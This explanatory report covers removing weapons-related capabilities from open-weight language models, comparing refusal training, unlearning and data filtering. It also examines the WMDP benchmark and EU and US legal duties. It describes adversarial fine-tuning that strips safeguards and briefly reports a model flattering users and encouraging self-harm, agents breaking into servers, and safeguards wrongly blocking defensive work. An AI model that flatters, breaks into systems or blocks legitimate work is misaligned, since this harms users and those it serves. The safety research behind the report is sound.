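# Removing harmful capabilities from open-weight language models: what regulation asks and what developers can show

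## Open weights, harmful capabilities and what removal means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have all published open-weight language models, which researchers and businesses value because they are cheap, adaptable and open to inspection. Anyone who downloads a model also gets any harmful capabilities it has. A harmful capability is the ability to give substantial help with serious harm, chiefly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and with large cyberattacks. Capability removal covers any method meant to make a model unable to give that help, not just trained to refuse.

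A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Large models have billions of weights, which start out random. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, while a training algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more selective body of text, for instance to make the model follow instructions or decline some of them.

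The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by that rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 440 times as much. Fine-tuning takes far less compute. The heaviest fine-tuning attack in the same study used about 305 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the original training text, and took about 17 hours on two chips.

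"Open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open-source". In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code; in science it also implies public data and methods. Many developers who describe their AI models as open release the weights but keep the training data or the full code private, as Özcan and colleagues point out, so an outsider can alter the model but cannot rebuild it. The weights are enough for someone who wants to misuse the model, but the missing parts matter a good deal to an official checking a safety claim. If a developer says it removed hazardous documents from the training data but keeps the data private, the official has to infer from the model's behaviour whether the filtering worked.

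### What publication takes away from the developer

Companies that keep their weights private usually offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets users send prompts to a model on the company's own servers. The company can therefore monitor traffic, screen prompts and responses with separate filtering programs, ask customers to identify themselves, and close accounts. CBS News (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, reports that Anthropic, for example, banned accounts after finding that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

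Few of these safeguards still work once the weights are published, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A filter is a separate program, so a user who runs the model on private hardware can leave it out even if the developer packages it with the weights. The user can also tamper with the model, which means changing its weights or internal workings. The best-studied form of tampering is adversarial fine-tuning, further training intended to undo safeguards or restore a removed capability. According to CBS News, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions stripped of their refusals. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for an ordinary purpose, and that standard evaluations often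 miss the change.

Copying is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If OpenAI stopped distributing the model, existing copies would still work. The company also cannot centrally monitor what people do with them. Many open-weight models are modified and reposted by several other parties, often in different countries, before they reach their eventual users. This makes it harder to establish who introduced a harmful behaviour and who should be held responsible for it.

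Any lasting protection must therefore be in the weights, where the people it is meant to stop can tamper with it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A developer can realistically aim only for a degree of tamper resistance, measured by how much data, computation and skill it takes to undo a safeguard by tampering.

### Four reasons a model may give no help

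A model that doesn't help with a dangerous request may be in any of four states, which differ in what someone who tampers with the model can recover.

Refusal training, the standard safeguard, fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests, but the model keeps the knowledge it would need to answer them.

A developer can suppress a capability's output while the knowledge behind it stays in the weights. This can be done with a filter outside the model or a change inside it that disrupts its processing whenever a forbidden subject comes up. With the internal change, the user gets gibberish or a wrong answer where a refusal-trained model would have declined.

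Removal can mean that the knowledge is gone from the model. Unlearning aims for this by changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that a model, unlike a database, has no entry to delete, because nobody can pick out the weights that hold one fact and cut them away. The sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without that document, which is often too expensive for large models. Unlearning algorithms instead adjust the existing model to approximate the same result, and researchers must test whether a given algorithm has erased the knowledge or only suppressed it. Researchers first developed unlearning to delete a person's data under European privacy law. Unlearning for safety is a different task because a capability draws on many documents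 and corresponds to no single record.

Developers can also use training-data filtering, which removes hazardous documents before training begins so that the model never learns the harmful capability and there is nothing to suppress or erase.

A harmless example shows how easily the first of these states can be mistaken for the last. Suppose one developer pretrains a model on the whole web and then fine-tunes it to profess ignorance of Spider-Man, while another removes every mention of Spider-Man from the text before pretraining. A tester asks both models a hundred questions, such as who raised Peter Parker, and both reply every time that they do not know. Then somebody briefly fine-tunes both models on a handful of comic-book questions. The first model can now name the aunt, the villains and the newspaper, including many details that the fine-tuning text never mentioned, because the information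 was in its weights from the start. The second has learned little beyond the few facts in the new text.

O'Brien and colleagues observed something close to this with real models. They compared training-data filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text. The two methods scored about the same on ordinary tests of hazardous biology. After further fine-tuning unrelated to biology, the protection from circuit breaking faded quickly, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of hazardous biology than before. These models were fairly small and lacked the usual training in following instructions, so the result may not hold unchanged for the largest models, but it shows that two models can get similar scores for quite different reasons.

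Never having learned the hazardous information is the strongest of the four states, but it still has gaps. The same experiments found that a filtered model can use hazardous information that a user supplies in the prompt. It may also generalise from what it did learn. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spider-Man might still produce something that looks like him. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same worry about unlearning, since a model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis might work it out again from the benign chemistry it retains. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that unwanted behaviour should ideally stay out of reach under deliberate attempts to extract it, in unfamiliar settings such as a foreign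 language, and after small amounts of fine-tuning. It judged that unlearning methods often fall short of this standard.

### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the published evidence on removal comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had academics and technical consultants write multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, at a cost of more than $200,000. An early version contained 4,157 questions. The conference version has 3,668, as does the copy in Inspect Evals, a UK government library of model tests. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, 1,273 of these concern biology and 408 chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity.

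Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores 25%, and a developer who has removed the knowledge hopes for a score close to that. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues proposed alongside the benchmark lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and a 34-billion-parameter model's score from 76.3% to 30.9%.

WMDP measures hazardous knowledge only by proxy, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Its questions cover material near the danger: precursors, neighbouring topics, and weapon components that do little by themselves. Li and colleagues checked this substitute against 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Their models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that WMDP measures hazardous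 knowledge, at least in biology. But a high score doesn't show that a model could help anyone build a weapon, as Li and colleagues note, since the model might be unable to put the facts together in the right order. Real assistance might also require reading images or operating software, which the questions do not test.

The scores can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model that knows no virology can appear quite well informed by picking up on patterns in how people write exams. They removed nearly a third of the questions, those that three other models could guess from the answers alone, which left 868.

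A low score is also ambiguous, because a model can score low and still have the knowledge. Inspect Evals prompts the model to reply with a single letter and counts the correct answers. A model that declined every question would presumably score near zero, and a result so far below chance ought to make an evaluator suspicious. But a model trained to choose letters at random would score 25% and appear to lack the knowledge. Li and colleagues addressed this problem by training a simple classifier to recover the right answers from the model's internal activity. The classifier did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that their method had done more than hide the knowledge. They concede, however, that the method does not stop people from retraining the knowledge into an open model. For an open-weight release, this limitation matters more than the classifier result, because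 anyone who has the weights is free to retrain the model.

### Dual use in biology and in cybersecurity

Dual-use knowledge has both good and harmful uses, so removing it from a model also deprives people who wanted it for good purposes. How much they lose depends on how cleanly the harmful part can be separated from the rest, which differs between biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, at least, knowledge lies on a gradient from general biology, through expert virology, to instructions for making a pathogen. When Li and colleagues applied unlearning to hazardous biology, the model's college biology scores held up, but its scores on introductory virology fell sharply. O'Brien and colleagues, whose stricter filter discarded about one pretraining document in twelve, saw no apparent net loss outside biology. Their check on harmless biology covered only high-school and college questions, and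 left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the hazardous material. Removal therefore seems to spare student-level biology, but these results don't show that it spares expert virology. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture, plausibly, that filtering works on hazardous biology because this knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents.

In cybersecurity, harmful knowledge is harder to separate from benign knowledge. In the early version of WMDP, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions were about reading low-level machine code, reviewing program functions or dissecting network traffic, all of which are routine work for people who defend computer systems. Finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to repair it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning such material may hurt defenders as much as attackers.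 They suggest that a company could serve the reduced model to the public and the full one to approved professionals. That arrangement depends on an API, so it doesn't help a developer who publishes a single set of weights for everybody. Restrictions on models have already hindered defenders. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models instead. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking ability, given how closely it is tied to defensive ability.

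These distinctions now matter in practice for developers in the European market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Providers of the most capable models who sign the Code commit to safeguards that are robust to fine-tuning attacks and other adversarial pressure. Refusal training is a poor way to meet this commitment for an open-weight model because it leaves the knowledge in place, and the question is whether any method of capability removal can do better.

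## Working out what EU law requires of an open-weight release

The AI Act places duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, but its rules on dangerous capabilities apply only to the most advanced models. A developer planning to publish weights therefore has to work out how the Act classifies its model before it can tell whether it must remove any capabilities. Most of the working definitions are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind developers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

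### Which models and developers fall under the Act

Under the Act, a general-purpose model has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Nobody can list all of those tasks, so the Commission uses a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. An unusually capable model may qualify even if its training compute was below the threshold.

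O'Brien and colleagues tested training-data filtering on models trained with less than a quarter of this test's compute threshold. Some of the best evidence for filtering therefore comes from models that the Act would probably not regulate.

The duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing them on the market, and the provider is the developer who uploads them, not the company that runs the repository. Developers outside the EU have the same duties unless they clearly exclude distribution and use in the EU. If they do, and a company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider. The Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, so a purely academic release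 may fall outside it.

### The open-source exemption

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

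The provider of a free and open-source release is exempt from the two documentation duties and does not have to appoint a representative. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the data behind them. The summary is mainly for copyright holders, but officials may also be able to use it as a rough check on a developer's claim that it filtered its data.

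The European Commission interprets the licence conditions strictly. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. The developer also loses the exemption if it charges indirectly, for instance by offering the model only on its own website and showing visitors paid advertisements there. It can sell optional technical support without losing the exemption.

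The Commission is more lenient about safety terms. A licence may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups of users. Developers may also verify users before giving them access. A developer could therefore prohibit weapons development without losing the exemption, though such a clause is unlikely to deter someone already planning a serious crime.

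The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of such models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security. For models without systemic risk, the exemption removes only administrative duties. These provisions do not require such a model to be free of harmful capabilities, whatever its licence, so its developer can publish the weights without testing for such capabilities.

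### Two worked examples

The systemic-risk category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP has them. For a dense language model, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, the Commission accepts the usual rule of thumb:

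computation = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose one developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 27 times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about a quarter of the threshold for systemic risk. A second developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20% above the systemic-risk threshold. If both developers publish under a qualifying open-source licence, their duties differ as follows.

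| Duty | 30 billion parameters, 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 100 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluating the model, and assessing and mitigating systemic risk | No | Yes |
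| Reporting serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity protection | No | Yes |

An official who doubts a developer's figure can check it against the hardware. The second method in the guidelines multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and 50% utilisation. The larger model would need about 6.7 million chip-hours on those assumptions. A developer who reported half that number for the same training run would have to explain the difference.

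These calculations cover only pretraining, while the presumption rests on cumulative compute. That total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, even samples that are later discarded, but excludes evaluations and failed experiments. The Commission wants developers to count any compute that directly updates the weights, so unlearning presumably brings a model closer to the threshold even though its purpose is to remove a capability.

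When developers use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, they can also leave out the parent's compute. A distilled model can therefore be very capable for its official compute figure. However, a model that matches the most advanced ones has systemic risk whatever its compute, and the Commission can designate a model it judges equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The smaller model in the example is probably outside the systemic-risk category, but its compute figure alone doesn't guarantee that.

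The Commission allows an error of 30% either way in the reported estimate. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, and any developer that close to the 10^25 threshold would be wise to prepare for the full set of duties.

### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Large training runs take months of planning, so the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before pretraining begins. The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model would so give notice before the model existed. In the notice, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate.

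The provider can use the same notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results and is strongly advised to describe the model's architecture, training and data. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model no longer counts as one with systemic risk, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

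This could work for a model only slightly above the threshold. The Commission judges "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models of the day, not a fixed level, and takes into account how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the leaders in one year and well behind them two years later.

However, removing capabilities will not take a model out of the systemic-risk category. The Commission rejects the argument that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk because of mitigations, whether applied or planned. Mitigations can count towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk, but they don't change the model's category. A filtered model is in much the same position, even though it never had the dangerous knowledge. The guidelines do invite providers to describe how they curated their data, but the legal test is whether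 the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and a model that knows no hazardous virology may still match them in nearly everything else. Successful filtering is much more useful for showing that the remaining risk is acceptable than for avoiding the category.

### The ban on AI-generated sexual imagery

One new prohibition applies regardless of a model's size. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the amendment bans AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

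On that description, a model that produces only text probably falls outside the part about intimate imagery. A model that turns text into pictures is more clearly at risk of being covered, even if its developer calls it a language model. A text model's position is less clear if it can produce written sexual material about children, which may count as "child sexual abuse material" depending on the definition, or if it writes instructions for an image generator as part of a larger system. A developer whose model could be used in either way should take legal advice on the enacted text and not assume that the word "imagery" excludes the model. Providers of models with systemic risk have to consider both kinds of content anyway, because the Code of Practice includes them among the examples to draw on when identifying risks.

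### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to mitigate a risk or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine is €15 million for a provider with a turnover below €500 million.

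Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* still gives that date after the Omnibus. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle, so a new fine-tuned version of an older model seems to keep the 2027 deadline.

The guidelines' only mention of unlearning concerns these older models. Providers need not retrain them or apply unlearning where this is impossible for actions already taken, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must explain such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary, which suggests that the Commission was thinking more about copyright than weapons.

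The Commission first used its new powers on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of legally binding information requests. One set, on safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring, went to companies that the Commission has not named, including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

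In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It says the replies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq links that number to the copyright requests. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right. Either way, a request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. Arab 48 also reports that the Commission draws on a panel of 60 experts and advises companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow.

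The AI Office has modest resources for checking difficult technical claims. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. Until these are ready, officials will depend heavily on evidence that developers supply.

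### Who has signed the Code, and what the others must do

The Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission publishes them, with the names of the signatories, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance.

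In September 2026 the list of signatories included several companies that publish weights, among them Mistral AI, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the best-known open-weight developers had not signed the Code, including Meta, Nvidia and the main Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported Meta's refusal when the Commission released its guidelines in July 2025.

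The Act still applies to developers who do not sign the Code. The European Commission expects them to report their own measures and explain how these meet the legal duties, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. It also warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A developer who has refused to sign may therefore still have to explain to the AI Office how its safeguards compare with those in the Code's safety chapter.

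Signing the Code has some advantages. The Commission focuses its checks on whether a signatory follows the Code, and may treat the signatory's commitments as a reason to reduce a fine. But following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and the Code is a temporary substitute until formal European standards are ready.

### What the safety chapter asks of a safeguard

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts, sets out ten commitments, each divided into detailed measures, with appendices on evaluation and security. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

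Measure 5.1 commits signatories to implementing safeguards, which the chapter calls safety mitigations. These must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Signatories must also take into account the model's "release and distribution strategy". A safeguard that is adequate for a model behind an API can therefore be inadequate for the same model once its weights are public.

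The measure then gives eight examples of mitigations. These include filtering inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users and fine-tuning a model to refuse, all of which offer little protection once the weights are public.

The first example of a mitigation is filtering the training data. The drafters illustrate it with data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as misreporting its own reasoning. They do not mention documents about pathogens, but the wording is broad enough to include them. Unlearning is not listed, but a signatory could still use it, either as a way of changing the model's behaviour or under the final example, which covers other emerging mitigations. The drafters come closest to describing capability removal in the chapter's introductory recitals, where they encourage targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial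 biomedical capabilities.

Appendix 1.3.3 lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk, alongside how a developer releases its model and the number and motivation of people who might misuse it. A developer who publishes weights therefore cannot credibly leave tampering out of its analysis, although the entry doesn't prohibit a vulnerable model. The glossary supports this reading, because the "model" whose risk a signatory assesses generally includes versions with few or no safety mitigations.

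### How hard developers have to test

In Appendix 3.2, Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to match at least the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario they are examining, and mention fine-tuning as one technique. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so an evaluation that only prompts it would normally fall short. Evaluators should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

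The chapter does not specify how capable these misuse actors are. But under its security provisions, the weakest group of outside attackers a company must guard against is about as strong as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million trying to break in. Evaluators who assumed the same budget for tampering would have to test far harder than most published studies do. At an assumed price of €4 per chip-hour, €1 million buys 250,000 chip-hours, while the most compute-intensive attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 34. The chapter does not require developers to apply the security definition to tampering, and a lone extremist would have much less money. Still, a developer who tests only against very weak attackers should explain that choice.

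Under Appendix 3.3, the more a developer relies on a mitigation when it judges the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation, including against fine-tuning. It must also consider how likely the mitigation is to become less effective. This is hard to assess for published weights, because attackers can keep improving their methods for years while the weights stay the same.

None of these provisions sets a numerical standard for robustness. The drafters wrote only "sufficiently", although they used numbers elsewhere, for example in asking for encryption with at least 256-bit security. They could have required a safeguard to withstand training on a certain number of tokens or a certain amount of spending. A fixed number might have gone out of date quickly, but without one a developer can't know in advance whether its tamper resistance is enough, and an official has no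 simple test to apply.

The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A developer therefore cannot meet a state-of-the-art requirement just by matching its competitors' safeguards. If every open-weight developer relied on refusal training, it might count as best practice, but research on filtering and tamper resistance would still set the higher standard.

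This higher standard expressly covers testing, so evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art methods to elicit capabilities and check mitigations. The mitigations only have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines broadly enough to include best practice. A developer could therefore have to attack its model with the latest techniques but be allowed to defend it with ordinary ones. The recitals narrow this gap, since signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. It will be hard to argue that a safeguard does this if current attacks can defeat it.

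### Does the Code require removal?

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 govern the release decision. Before release, a signatory must decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. It must also include a safety margin in case evaluations missed something or people circumvent or deactivate mitigations. Measure 4.2 permits release only if the risk is acceptable. The signatory justifies its conclusion in a Model Report to the AI Office.

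Lawyers could read these provisions in two ways. Under the stricter reading, a developer must remove a harmful capability whenever the risk would be unacceptable with it still in the model. Under the looser reading, the developer may choose any mitigation, or none, as long as the total risk is acceptable.

An invented example shows where the two readings differ. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model uses a test of hazardous biology, considers a score above 60 unacceptable, and keeps a safety margin of ten points. It can release only a model that scores 50 or less. With refusal training, the model scores 20, but it scores 70 after evaluators fine-tune the refusals away. A second version, trained on filtered data, scores 30 at first and 45 after the same fine-tuning.

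Under the stricter reading, the developer cannot publish the first version. Only refusal training keeps its score down, and both Measure 5.1 and the safety margin require the developer to allow for that training failing. The filtered version passes, but the developer still has to test the filtering thoroughly, because the case for release depends entirely on it. The developer should also check what the model can do when a user supplies the missing information in a prompt. If no removal method brings the score below 50, the developer must keep the weights private or find another way to make the risk acceptable.

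A developer who prefers the looser reading has good arguments from the text. The eight mitigations are examples, and no provision makes any of them compulsory. Samwald and colleagues also accept other means that achieve equal or better safety, and they want measures to be proportionate to the risk. The developer might argue that a model scoring 70 on a written test gives little practical help, because the real obstacle to making a biological weapon is laboratory skill. It might add that anyone can already download equally capable models.

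The Code gives some support to the comparison with existing models. A developer can reduce its evaluation duties by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with acceptable risk. The developer must know the reference model in detail, and there must be no known difference between the two, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. A closed model would therefore usually be a poor reference for an open-weight release. A dangerous model does not become a safe reference because a rival has published it, since there must be no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

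The looser reading fits the wording better, because the Code requires a result and leaves the method to the developer. But the two readings have much the same effect when evaluators can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and find a capability above the developer's own limit. The developer in the example can't keep its limit at 60, publish a model that scores 70 after easy tampering, and call the risk acceptable because the model normally refuses. It has to remove the capability, withhold the weights, or raise the limit.

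The system's weak point is that developers can raise the limit, because they choose their own tiers and safety margins. A limit of 85 would let the refusal-trained version through without any removal. Developers must justify these choices to the AI Office, which can question them. The Code's practical effect on open-weight models will therefore depend more on whether a small group of officials is prepared to reject a developer's definition of acceptable risk than on how lawyers interpret "sufficiently robust".

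### Withdrawal, recall and the end of the security duty

If a risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The Commission can also demand a recall under the Act. Once the weights are public, a recall can remove the official download page and pressure European businesses to stop using the model. These steps would reduce casual use, but existing copies would still work, and people inclined to misuse the model would be especially unlikely to give it up.

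The measure also suggests changing the licence, but this has the same weakness. Measure 5.1 includes a more useful option, holding back the weights at first. A developer can offer the model through an API, watch how people use and attack it, and publish the weights later if the safeguards hold. This only helps if the developer also tests fine-tuning, since ordinary API traffic reveals little about what people could do with the weights.

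Signatories must protect a model's weights against theft until they make them publicly available for download or securely delete them. This security duty exempts any model that is less capable than at least one that the public can already download, so it can end earlier or never begin. The duty to maintain appropriate safety mitigations has no such end point, and the duty to monitor the model also continues after release.

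A developer that applies unlearning to a finished model publishes the altered weights but still holds the unpublished original, which has the harmful capability. Under the glossary, one model can have several versions with different safeguards, so the developer probably must keep protecting the original until it securely deletes it, unless a more capable model is already available for download. Without that protection, a thief could take the original and would not need to reverse the unlearning.

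## Working out what US and Chinese rules require

Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the main American and Chinese rules do not require a developer to show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning. The binding American laws on the most capable models come from California, New York and Illinois, and mostly require developers to publish and report information. Federal policy on releases is largely voluntary, although several bills in Congress would change that. China regulates the services that companies offer to the public more closely than the weights they publish.

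### Which developers the state laws cover

California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, with much the same wording. All three laws apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. As in the EU, the count includes fine-tuning and other later training by the developer.

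Neither developer in the earlier EU examples comes near the states' compute threshold. The larger model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about an eighth of the threshold. A dense model with 400 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens would exceed it, since 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26.

Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report, disclose serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large developers, so there is little to enforce the smaller company's duties.

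These thresholds leave out many open-weight models that could matter for misuse. In the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), California's legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may call for more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and take account of views from the open-source community.

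None of the three laws exempts open weights. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights fits this definition better than offering an API, because API users cannot copy the model. SB 53 does not count giving a model to someone primarily to develop or evaluate it as deployment, so a company can share weights with outside testers before release. Using this exception for a public download would be hard to justify.

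The RAISE Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. Otherwise, under the amended text from the New York State Senate, it applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. A developer that uploads weights to a public repository can hardly keep them out of the state, though New York may have difficulty collecting a penalty from a company with no American business.

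The laws do not cover most people who tamper with a published model. SB 53 counts someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens, the number used in the heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The original developer therefore has to deal with the risk of tampering before release.

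### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which mitigations it applies, how it reviews their adequacy before deployment, and how it uses outside assessors. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which leaves less room for generalities. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

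The developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in the model card they customarily publish with a model.

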